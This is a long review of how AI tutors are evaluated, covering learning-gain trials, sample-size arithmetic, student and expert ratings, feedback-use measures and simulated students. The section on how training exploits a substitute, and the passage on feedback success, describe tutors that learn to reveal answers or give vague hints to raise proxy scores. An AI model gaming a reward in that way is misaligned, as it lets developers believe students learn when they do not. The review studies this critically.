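An equivalence test is still better than treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of equality. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared mathematics hints from ChatGPT with hints by human tutors and found no significant difference. The study divided 274 participants among three conditions and four topics, so it could easily have missed a difference that matters.

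### Clear differences in teaching but not in learning

In a second part of *StudentBench*, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans that different AI tutors had written for the same student, without knowing which model had written each plan. They completed 2,028 comparisons, judging each pair on eight criteria, such as whether the plan addressed the student's mistakes and whether the practice problems were correct.

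The experts rated Anthropic's Opus models highly, and on lesson planning Opus 5's ratings differed significantly from those of nine of the 12 other versions tested. When the experts preferred a tutor's practice problems, students were also less likely to dispute the answers (rank correlation 0.77).

Northcutt and colleagues also used a program to check each conversation for six teaching behaviors, such as asking the student to explain or to attempt a problem early. Tutors from the same company had similar scores, and the companies' ranges didn't overlap. The next table compares average scores on these six behaviors with learning gains for the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects.

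| Tutor | Learning gain in points (95% interval) | Average of the six indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) | 66% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 (12.0 to 16.2) | 68% |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 (11.3 to 16.0) | 86% |
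| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 (11.1 to 15.9) | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) | 73% |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 (9.8 to 14.5) | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) | 66% |
| Human tutors | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) | 61% |
| Control group | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) | – |

The AI tutors' ranking by indicator score is unrelated to their ranking by learning gains, with a rank correlation of about −0.01. Opus 5 had the highest indicator score but came tenth in learning gains. The human tutors had the lowest indicator score and one of the larger learning gains, though the scoring rules may work differently on speech than on typed chat.

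The learning gains hardly distinguish the 12 tutors, so they are weak evidence that experts and indicators reward things that don't help students learn. The gap between the highest and lowest gains is 3.9 points, about what sampling error alone would produce on average if all the tutors were equally good. A test for any difference among the 12 gave p = .755 after correction for running three such tests, and the uncorrected value would still be about .25.

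The table also allows a rough estimate of how reliable the average gains are. Their variance is 1.77, and sampling error accounts for about 1.45 of it:

reliability of the average gains = (1.77 − 1.45) ÷ 1.77 = 0.18

Even a rubric whose scores perfectly tracked true differences in learning would therefore have an expected correlation of only √0.18, or 0.43, with these gains. With 12 tutors, the observed correlation could easily be zero by chance. The result therefore neither refutes nor validates the rubrics.

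The AI tutors were similar, which makes any relationship hard to find. All 12 were capable models with the same prompts, software and teaching time. Two of the six indicators, asking several questions and responding to what the student had said, appeared in at least 99% of sessions with every AI tutor, so they couldn't distinguish good tutors from bad ones. A rubric might still identify a very poor tutor, such as one that only gives answers, but *StudentBench* did not include one.

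The study's comparisons of prompts show that small samples can mislead. Northcutt and colleagues tried longer prompts that told the tutor to let students attempt a problem before giving hints and to ask for explanations. Many tutoring rubrics would reward both behaviors. In a pilot in quantitative reasoning, the average gain was 8.9 points with the longer prompts and 14.3 with the short ones. In later tests with two other tutors, average gains were 3.5 and 4.6 points higher with the longer prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant for any single tutor, and the later groups took part at different times.

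Northcutt and colleagues also examined why some students gained more. In quantitative sessions, students tended to send more messages when the tutor replied faster. Those who sent more messages tended to give more correct practice answers, and those who gave more correct answers tended to gain more. But a capable, motivated student would probably send more messages, answer more questions correctly and learn more with any tutor. When the researchers compared tutors instead of sessions, the number of student messages correlated only weakly with learning (rank correlation 0.20).

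### How many learners would a ranking take?

The standard deviation of individual learning gains in *StudentBench* was about 16.3 points, since the 4.085-point equivalence margin was a quarter of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two tutors at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many learners for each tutor:

learners per tutor = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

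For a difference of two points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 16.34² ÷ 4, or about 1,050 learners per tutor. Two points is about half a question on a 27-question test, but it is a third of what AI tutoring added over the control group, so a school choosing between tutors might reasonably care about it. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,200 learners per tutor.

Adjusting for scores on the first test lowers the requirement slightly, from 1,050 to about 930, because the confidence intervals in the table imply a standard deviation of about 15.4 points after adjustment. *StudentBench* had between 153 and 179 sessions for each of the 12 tutors, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least nearly five points, which is most of the benefit of having an AI tutor at all.

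Testing 12 tutors on 1,050 learners each would take 12,600 participants. At $50 each, their payments alone would come to $630,000. Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 people to get their sample, so at the same rate the larger study would need more than 350,000 invitations. Even then, 1,050 learners per tutor would only be enough to compare one pair of tutors chosen in advance. Comparing all 66 pairs would require a correction for multiple comparisons, and therefore more learners.

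Longer tests would reduce the number. A student who has a 50% chance on each of 27 questions and learns nothing will still get different scores on the two tests. Over many such students, the gains would have a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Questions that vary in difficulty produce less noise, but much of the variation in gains probably still comes from the tests being short.

Having each student learn different topics from different tutors would also help, because differences in ability between students then largely cancel out. Kestin and colleagues (2025) used this approach, called a crossover design, to compare an AI tutor with active-learning classes in physics. According to the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), they had 194 students and found an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations for the AI tutor. In *StudentBench*, the advantage of AI tutoring over no tutoring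 was about 0.3 standard deviations of students' starting scores. A crossover study requires topics that don't build on one another, since a student who has learned a good method from one tutor may use it with the next.

### When practice scores mislead

Test scores are useful for judging a tutor only if students take the test without the tutor's help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-4 in high school mathematics. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used only textbooks and notes.

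Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from the business school that led the research, reports that students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, taken without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

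This trial included a poor tutor, GPT Base, of the kind missing from *StudentBench*. Most tutoring rubrics penalize giving away the answer, so they would have ranked GPT Base below GPT Tutor, as the exam did. Going by practice scores, both would have seemed better than no AI. But a school couldn't have told from even an excellent rubric score for GPT Tutor that students using it would learn no more than students with a textbook.

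Help during practice doesn't always harm later performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided knowledge test immediately afterwards, and the advantage lasted a week. Their essays were hardly better while they had access to AI, but a week later, when everyone wrote without it, their writing had improved in style and relevance. So scores earned with AI can also underestimate learning.

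The timing of the test also mattered in a trial with more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether practice software included AI help and whether students had to show mastery (three correct answers in a row) before moving on. They tested the students again a week later.

AI help made students more likely to correct a mistake on the next attempt. The mastery rule led more students to get three questions in a row right but did not by itself improve their results a week later. Combining the two looked more promising, but the gains were only marginally significant and came mainly from material the students had practiced. Reporting only how many students reached mastery would have made the rule look much more successful than it was. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that AI help can add some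 benefit to ordinary practice software when it gets students to learn from their mistakes.

Tests during or just after tutoring may also be too easy to show differences between good tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. When students got a mathematics question wrong, some received a written hint, while others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM. Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before the student saw it.

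| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the same question correctly on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gets at least one follow-up question right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Gets the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

More than 90% of students with either kind of tutor succeeded on the first two measures, which left little room for one kind to do better than the other. On the question about the next topic, which was harder, LearnLM had a 5.5-point advantage over human tutors. But the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the evidence for an advantage is only suggestive. A trial would need about 1,200 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and this one probably had fewer than 400, judging by the widths of its intervals.

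The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with little or no change, so these experts judged most single replies favorably. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking guiding questions after students had lost patience. Because the tutors corrected this, the trial can't show how much students would have learned from LearnLM alone.

In another trial, AI helped human tutors instead of writing to students directly. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes Tutor CoPilot, which suggests three replies the tutor could send to the student. Among the 1,000 elementary school students in the trial, those whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was as high as nine points for students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors.

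### When the replies aren't what matters

Students can also learn different amounts from the same chatbot. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave high school students in Taipei a five-month Python course with a chatbot that held back answers until they had made an effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on their earlier attempts and conversations with the chatbot.

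At the end, students took a written exam in person without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (margin of error about 0.13). Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with and without the adaptive order had the same chatbot, so scoring its replies with a rubric would be unlikely to show why one group learned more.

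A model judge rated the students' conversations as more productive in the adaptive group. This doesn't show that the group had a better tutor, because the judge wasn't rating the chatbot. Students in the adaptive group also spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, although they completed about the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains nearly all of the gain. They note that this part of their analysis can't prove cause and effect, because they didn't assign effort at random.

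A good tutor also has little effect if students rarely use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khan Academy with Khanmigo, the AI tutor that comes with its practice exercises. Being assigned to use them raised students' mathematics achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, which is similar to the benefit of Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt.

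Sal Khan, who runs Khan Academy, prefers a larger estimate. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he highlights a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for students below grade level, after adjusting for a full year of active participation. The smaller figure estimates what a school can expect if it assigns students to the program, while Khan's estimates the benefit for students below grade level who keep using it. His estimate requires further assumptions because researchers can't randomly assign persistence. Neither figure isolates the effect of Khanmigo's replies.

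Low use of AI tutors is common. NSSA's *Research on AI Tutoring*, from a Stanford tutoring research group, reports that students who used one AI tutoring program averaged only two to five minutes a week on it. *StudentBench* required an hour of tutoring and left out students who barely took part, so its results may be weak evidence of what happens when students can ignore the tutor.

An AI tutor may also draw students away from other useful work. In a trial with 2,379 students, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some university classes access to an AI tutor. When they compared sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and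 not statistically significant at the usual level.

Final grades are an imperfect measure of learning because they may include coursework and participation, but a reviewer who read only the tutor's replies could not have predicted this result. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts it with a study in which a little AI-powered practice seemed to help struggling middle school students with mathematics. The effect of a tutor therefore depends on the students and on what they would otherwise be doing.

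### The limits of learning outcomes

Researchers who measure learning directly still have to choose what to test, and the gains they find from tutoring depend on that choice, just as value-added scores for teachers do. *StudentBench* tested students on GRE questions immediately after one hour of teaching, so it can't show whether they remembered the methods a month later or became better at mathematics in general. A test that closely matches the lesson will usually show larger gains than a broad exam, which may partly explain why Kestin and colleagues found such a large effect. A developer who trained tutors to raise scores on a narrow test could end up with tutors that are good at little besides test preparation.

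Tests of lasting learning can take so long that developers may replace the tutor before the results arrive. Students in the Python course finished in June 2025, but Chung and colleagues did not publish their results until August 2026. *StudentBench* was much faster, with a paper in September 2026 on sessions held that summer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models by then.

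*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial in which teachers compared an AI platform with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams British students take at about 16. Students with the platform did better on written answers in physics, chemistry and biology. But many students dropped out, the follow-up was short, and the company that makes the platform paid for the study. The paper recommends repeating such small trials as the technology changes and combining the results. This would give schools more recent evidence, but each trial would still be too noisy to rank similar tutors.

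Results from older models may stay useful longer than the pace of new releases suggests. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor on tests of reasoning. The paper suggests that most of the teaching tasks didn't need the newer model's extra ability. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the versions taught equally well, because the studies also differed in their students, subjects and tests.

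## Learner ratings, use of feedback and simulated students as substitutes for learning

Learning trials are slow, and few developers can recruit a thousand learners for each tutor. Many instead ask people which tutor they prefer, check whether students act on a tutor's feedback, or have a model predict what students would do next. These measures can substitute for a test of learning only if they correlate with how much students learn.

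### Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

The simplest substitute is student ratings, which universities have used for decades. Students rate their instructor at the end of a course, and many universities consider the average ratings when they decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The best evidence on these ratings comes from courses with many sections, each taught by a different instructor, where all students take the same final exam. If students learn more from highly rated instructors, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

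In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and reported a correlation of 0.43, which hundreds of later papers cited. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) covered 97 studies and found a much weaker relationship.

| Studies | Average correlation (95% interval) | Corrected for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
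| The 34 that adjusted for students' earlier ability | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.32) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

The correction matters because many of these studies covered ten or fewer sections. With ten sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will report large correlations even when the true correlation is zero. Adjusting for earlier ability matters too, since universities rarely assign students to sections at random.

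Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated instructors. Their results are strong evidence against a correlation near 0.43, but a weak relationship is still possible. The correction relies heavily on the largest studies, and the three largest samples all come from one paper, with correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. Exam averages are also noisy. Among studies that adjusted for ability and had at least 30 sections, the average correlation was 0.08. If a section's exam average had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation between ratings and instructors' true effects would be 0.08 ÷ √0.40, or 0.13, which is still a very weak basis for a promotion.

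*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) shows one way that ratings can mislead. The researchers randomly assigned introductory physics students at Harvard either to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class, where students worked on problems themselves. Both groups covered the same content with the same handouts. Students in the active class learned more but felt that they had learned less. The Hechinger Report adds that the lecture students agreed more strongly that the instructor was effective, and that the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the next semester. Students may mistake the ease of following a polished explanation for learning, and chatbots are very good at producing polished explanations.

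Students don't always prefer lectures, though. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial that asked about the same kinds of feelings, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. Students who do prefer lectures are also sometimes right. In *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics*, students were more satisfied with a partly lecture-based course than with a fully active one (9.4 against 8.0 out of 10), and their test scores also improved more. How far ratings mislead seems to depend on the students and the subject, so a university couldn't correct them simply by reversing them.

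Surveys of schoolchildren have predicted learning better than university ratings have. In the MET project's math data, the Tripod survey predicted teachers' underlying value-added about twice as well as the Framework for Teaching did. Its correlation with underlying value-added was 0.37, and would be about 0.46 after correcting for noise in the survey. Tripod asks students to describe what their teacher does, which may be easier than judging how much they have learned. But specific questions can't be the whole explanation, because university forms often include them too, such as how clearly the instructor explains. Uttl and colleagues found almost no relationship with learning when they averaged all the questions on those forms. It's unclear whether a survey like Tripod would work for a chatbot that students use for a few minutes at a time.

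### Choosing between two tutors

Developers often ask people to compare two tutors in what they call an arena. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, 2025), 189 educators played students in 49 learning scenarios. They talked to one model and then another, without knowing which models they were, and said which conversation had helped them more with their learning goal. About three reviewers from a pool of 206 educators and experts then read each pair of conversations, assessed it on a 25-item rubric, and then chose between the two tutors.

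The LearnLM Team turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each tutor a strength so that:

probability that people prefer A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Excluding ties, the experts thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better tutor in 61% of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o and 82% of those with GPT-4o, an older version of the same OpenAI model. Those figures make Gemini about 1.6 times as strong as ChatGPT-4o and 4.5 times as strong as GPT-4o. The formula then predicts that experts would prefer ChatGPT-4o to GPT-4o about 74% of the time. The strengths are a convenient summary of many comparisons, but they measure only whatever people had in mind when they chose.

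The educators who played students seem to have judged the tutors by different criteria from the experts who read the conversations. The role-players ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, while the experts ranked Gemini first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it was a bad tutor. The LearnLM Team suggests that students often like help that isn't good teaching. That's plausible, given the Harvard experiment, but the experts had also just filled in a long rubric about good teaching, which may have influenced their choice. Nobody took a test afterwards, so the arena can't show whose preferences better matched what students would learn.

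### Likes and dislikes

Outside an arena, most students never give an opinion. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, provided automatic comments on 20,255 essay drafts by 1,899 students in a university English course. About half of the students never opened the feedback. The others could like or dislike each comment, but did so for only about 3% of the comments they viewed. Of these 597 ratings, 92% were likes.

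Four experienced English teachers also rated a sample of the comments. Their average rating was 4.12 for comments that students liked and 3.83 for comments that students disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant. Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students judge fundamentally different things. They may be right, but the study could easily have missed a real connection between the teachers' and students' ratings. Students disliked only about 45 comments in total, and the teachers agreed only moderately with each other about overall quality (0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa).

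Comparing feedback systems instead of single comments gives different results. Students received comments from three systems in rotation, one for each essay. All three used GPT-4o to correct the text. One explained the corrections with fixed templates, and the other two had GPT-4o write the explanations.

| System | Teachers' average rating | Likes as a share of students' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 3.14 | 90% |
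| GPT-4o, simple version | 4.51 | 95% |
| GPT-4o, one comment for each edit | 4.36 | 93% |

Teachers and students ranked the three systems in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and in another sample the teachers reversed the top two. Ratings that are nearly useless for judging single comments may still help to compare whole systems, because averaging removes much of the noise. Coyne and colleagues did not test the students' English before and after they used the systems, so neither the teachers' ratings nor the students' can show which system improved it most.

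### Whether students use the feedback

A student can like a comment and then ignore it, so some researchers look at what students do next. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) analyzed 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a program failed a test, a GPT-4 tutor commented on it, and the student could revise and resubmit it.

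Niousha and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each submission with the next one. For every sentence of feedback, GPT-4.1 decided whether it had influenced the student's changes and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. This gives two scores:

relevance = sentences used ÷ all sentences

success = sentences applied correctly ÷ sentences used

If a student acts on three of four sentences and applies two of them correctly, relevance is 0.75 and success is 0.67.

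The course used one tutor in fall 2024 and another in fall 2025. The 2025 tutor first picked the student's likely misconceptions from a list that instructors had written. GPT-4.1 also scored both tutors on the eight questions from MRBench, three of which appear in the table.

| Measure | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the mistake | 94% | 98% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 94% | 99.7% |
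| Makes the next step clear | 89% | 88% |
| Relevance (range over five assignments) | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Success (range over five assignments) | 26–60% | 52–56% |

Both tutors scored so high on the rubric that it could hardly distinguish them, but relevance was clearly higher for the newer tutor on every assignment. Its success was higher on the first two assignments, slightly lower on the fourth, and not significantly different on the other two.

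These differences may not be due to the tutors, because each semester had different students. The measures are also uncertain, because students could see which tests their program had failed, and a change that matches the tutor's feedback may have come from the test results instead.

Two people checked the labels for 20 interactions. They agreed at a kappa of 0.89 on relevance and 0.80 on success. GPT-4.1 agreed with them at 0.67 to 0.76 on relevance and 0.80 to 1.00 on success. On the rubric, the two people agreed at 0.76, while GPT-4.1 agreed with one at 0.65 and the other at 0.44. Raters plausibly find it easier to recognize a change in the code than to judge the quality of a hint. But 20 interactions is a very small sample. If these were 20 independent yes-or-no judgments, about half of them "yes", a kappa of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.26. The true margin may be narrower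 because each interaction contains several sentences.

Niousha and colleagues then checked whether relevance and success predicted how helpful students found the feedback, though they don't claim that helpfulness measures learning. The odds that students called the feedback helpful were about 1.5 times as high when they had used every sentence of it as when they had used none. Niousha and colleagues report that use of feedback is more strongly associated with helpfulness than rubric quality is. Its association was more consistently significant, but neither predicted helpfulness well. Relevance and success reached a pseudo-R² of 0.0047 and the rubric questions reached 0.0048, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Even the slight link between success and helpfulness may come partly from the students' rating scale, because its top rating was "helpful, all fixed".

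The study's clearest warning is that students succeeded more often when feedback gave away the answer, probably because they copied it. With the 2025 tutor, average success was 79% when feedback revealed the answer and 53% when it didn't. With the 2024 tutor, the figures were 68% and 51%. A tutor rewarded only for students' success would learn to give answers away, and its students might do better in practice but worse on an exam, as some did in the GPT-4 trial.

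### Predicting the student's next answer

A developer who wants to train a tutor needs a score for each of thousands of replies, and can't wait for students to answer them all. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a prediction instead:

1. They collected several possible replies for the same moment in a math conversation, one from a human tutor and the others from language models.
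2. A "student model" estimated how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply.
3. GPT-4o scored each reply on a rubric, which included not giving away the final answer.
4. The researchers averaged the two scores and trained a small language model to favor the higher-scoring replies.

| Who wrote the replies | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
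| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| The trained tutor | 65% | 9.37 |

The trained tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct answer mainly by asking for smaller, more concrete steps. In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o calculated the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2. The predicted chance was 59% for GPT-4o's reply and 84% for the trained tutor's.

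A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit. In the algebra example, a student who still thinks that 2(x + 3) equals 2x + 3 would almost certainly answer "What is 2 × 3?" correctly. Breaking a problem into steps is still often good teaching, and Scarlatos and colleagues note that most of the trained tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic.

There are also reasons to doubt the predictions. The same student model chose the training examples and graded the finished tutor, so any errors it made would count in the tutor's favor. GPT-3.5 simulated the students in these conversations, and Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

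They describe the student model as highly accurate because, given one student who went on to answer correctly and one who didn't, it gives the first a higher chance of answering correctly 76% of the time. But it could achieve this by recognizing strong students and easy questions. Training a tutor requires predicting which of several replies would work best for the same student, which is harder. When two university students ranked replies in this way, their rankings correlated at only 0.06 (Kendall's tau), so they agreed on the order of barely more than half of the pairs. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies highest, but with so little agreement this is weak evidence.

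Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, found that the strategies tutors use are highly indicative of how students do. But tutors choose strategies partly in response to how the student is already doing. A tutor may ask harder questions because a student is succeeding, for example, so the finding doesn't show that the strategies cause the outcomes.

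### How realistic are simulated students?

A simulated student writes whole messages, so a developer can run complete tutoring sessions without people. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such messages match those of real students. They used online conversations between human tutors and middle school students about math problems. For each student message, the simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version, which the researchers compared with the real one.

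| Simulator | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same mistake, when the student made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, also given an example conversation | 51% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, with time to reason | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of how this student behaved | 51% | 68% | 19% |

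The models that received only a prompt gave too many correct answers and hardly ever made the real student's mistake. Even with a summary of the conversation it was simulating, GPT-4.1 (last row) reproduced only about a fifth of the mistakes. A developer testing a new tutor would never have such a summary.

Prompted models also wrote too much. GPT-4.1, given an example conversation, averaged about 11 words a message, while real students averaged 4. Training on real conversations made the style more realistic, but the trained models' messages were rather alike. Real students varied more, with some writing a lot and others constantly sounding helpless.

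Matching individual messages is a strict standard. The same student might write something else on another day, so nobody knows the highest score a simulator could reach. A simulator could have realistic habits overall without predicting any particular message. But giving too many correct answers is a problem even if we only require realistic habits, because we can't test how well a tutor diagnoses mistakes if its simulated students seldom make realistic ones.

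Even if a simulated student matched past messages perfectly, it might not respond to different tutoring as a real student would. Adak and colleagues call the ability to do so interventional fidelity. They point out that a simulator might be good enough to rank questions by difficulty and still be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches by questioning.

### How training exploits a substitute

Every simulator overrates some replies and underrates others. When a developer generates many replies and rewards the ones with the best simulated results, too many of the rewarded replies will be ones the simulator overrates, and the tutor will learn to write more like them. For example, a language model playing a confused student can already multiply out a bracket, so it may appear to understand after any vague hint. A tutor trained on such students could learn to give vague hints that leave real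 students as confused as before.

A tutor can be rewarded for giving away answers even when the simulator is accurate, because real students can also use an answer without understanding it. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated students in which a stronger reward for solving the problem made the tutor reveal more solutions. Stricter teaching requirements reduced this but also lowered the number of problems solved.

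Even if a rubric penalizes a tutor for stating the final answer, the tutor may still do all the difficult work. The algebra student can already solve an equation like 2x + 6 = 14. If the tutor multiplies out the bracket and then asks for x, the student will probably answer correctly and the rubric won't penalize the tutor for revealing x, but the student may get the next bracket wrong again.

More realistic simulators would help, but developers could run into the same problem when training them. Scarlatos and colleagues tried training simulated students on automatic scores for realism, and warn that such a simulator may learn to exploit errors in the scoring. They recommend having human experts check the results.

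### The test a substitute must pass

Suppose a school tries two tutors, each with weaker and stronger students. It records how often students answer the tutor's next question correctly and how well they do on a later test taken without help. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Correct next answers | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A, weaker students | 40% | 30% |
| Tutor A, stronger students | 80% | 70% |
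| Tutor B, weaker students | 50% | 25% |
| Tutor B, stronger students | 90% | 65% |

Across the four groups, correct next answers correlate with test scores at 0.93 because stronger students do better on both. But with each kind of student, tutor B produces more correct next answers and lower test scores than the other tutor, so a school that chose its tutor by correct next answers would choose the worse one.

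A substitute is useful for choosing between tutors only if the tutors' averages on it predict how much their learners gain. Correlations across individual students can be very misleading about this. In *StudentBench*, more active students tended to learn more, but the number of messages a tutor's students sent was only weakly related to how much that tutor taught.

So far, researchers have run a test much like this one only on ratings of human teachers, and the university ratings did badly. The studies of arenas, essay comments and code feedback compared their measures with other people's opinions, and the study of simulated students compared its simulations with real students' messages. None of these studies compared tutors by how much learners gained.

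The relationship also has to hold for new tutors. A developer could randomly assign learners to a range of tutors, estimate the relationship from some of the tutors, and test how well it predicts learning gains with the rest. The rest should include tutors trained to do well on the substitute, because such training is most likely to break the relationship. They should also include a few poor tutors, such as one that only gives answers, to check that the substitute can identify them.

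If the true correlation between tutors' averages were 0.70 and neither measure had any noise, the developer would need about 14 tutors for an 80% chance of detecting it. If learning gains were as noisy as those in *StudentBench* (a reliability of 0.18), the expected correlation would fall to 0.70 × √0.18, or 0.30, and the developer would need about 85 tutors. Using tutors that differ more in quality, and testing each with more learners, would reduce that number.

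## Empathy, sycophancy and other behaviors without a test score

Researchers rate psychotherapists much as they rate teachers. They score recordings of sessions and compare the scores with how much patients improve. This comparison can show whether the weak link between ratings and results is specific to teaching. It also matters because many people now turn to language models for emotional support. Other behaviors, such as flattery, have no equivalent of a final exam or a symptom questionnaire, so developers have to check scores for them in other ways.

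### Do better-rated therapists get better results?

Therapy researchers usually rate how closely a therapist follows a treatment's techniques (adherence) and how skillfully the therapist uses them (competence). *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of 36 studies. Adherence correlated with patients' outcomes at 0.02 and competence at 0.07, and neither correlation was significantly different from zero.

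The studies' results differed more than chance would explain. Competence was more closely related to outcomes in studies of depression and in studies that did not adjust for the alliance (the working relationship between therapist and patient). Webb and colleagues think adherence and competence may play little role in recovery, but they warn against relying on an average over such different studies.

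Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, reached a more positive conclusion from 62 studies. Competence correlated with outcomes at 0.17, though adherence still had no significant correlation (0.06). They suggest that many older studies measured technique crudely, for example by counting how often a therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation, while newer studies use better scales. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a small correlation (0.10) between adherence and outcomes in therapy for children and teenagers.

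The correlation of 0.17 doesn't show that competence improves results. Some therapists get better results with all their patients, perhaps because they are warmer, and raters may also score them as more competent. In seven studies that allowed for such differences between therapists, Power and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03. But the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the result is consistent with both no relationship and a correlation of 0.17. The adjustment may also remove some of the benefit of competence that a clinic wants to measure, because if skillful therapists do better with everyone, some of their advantage will be counted as a general difference between therapists.

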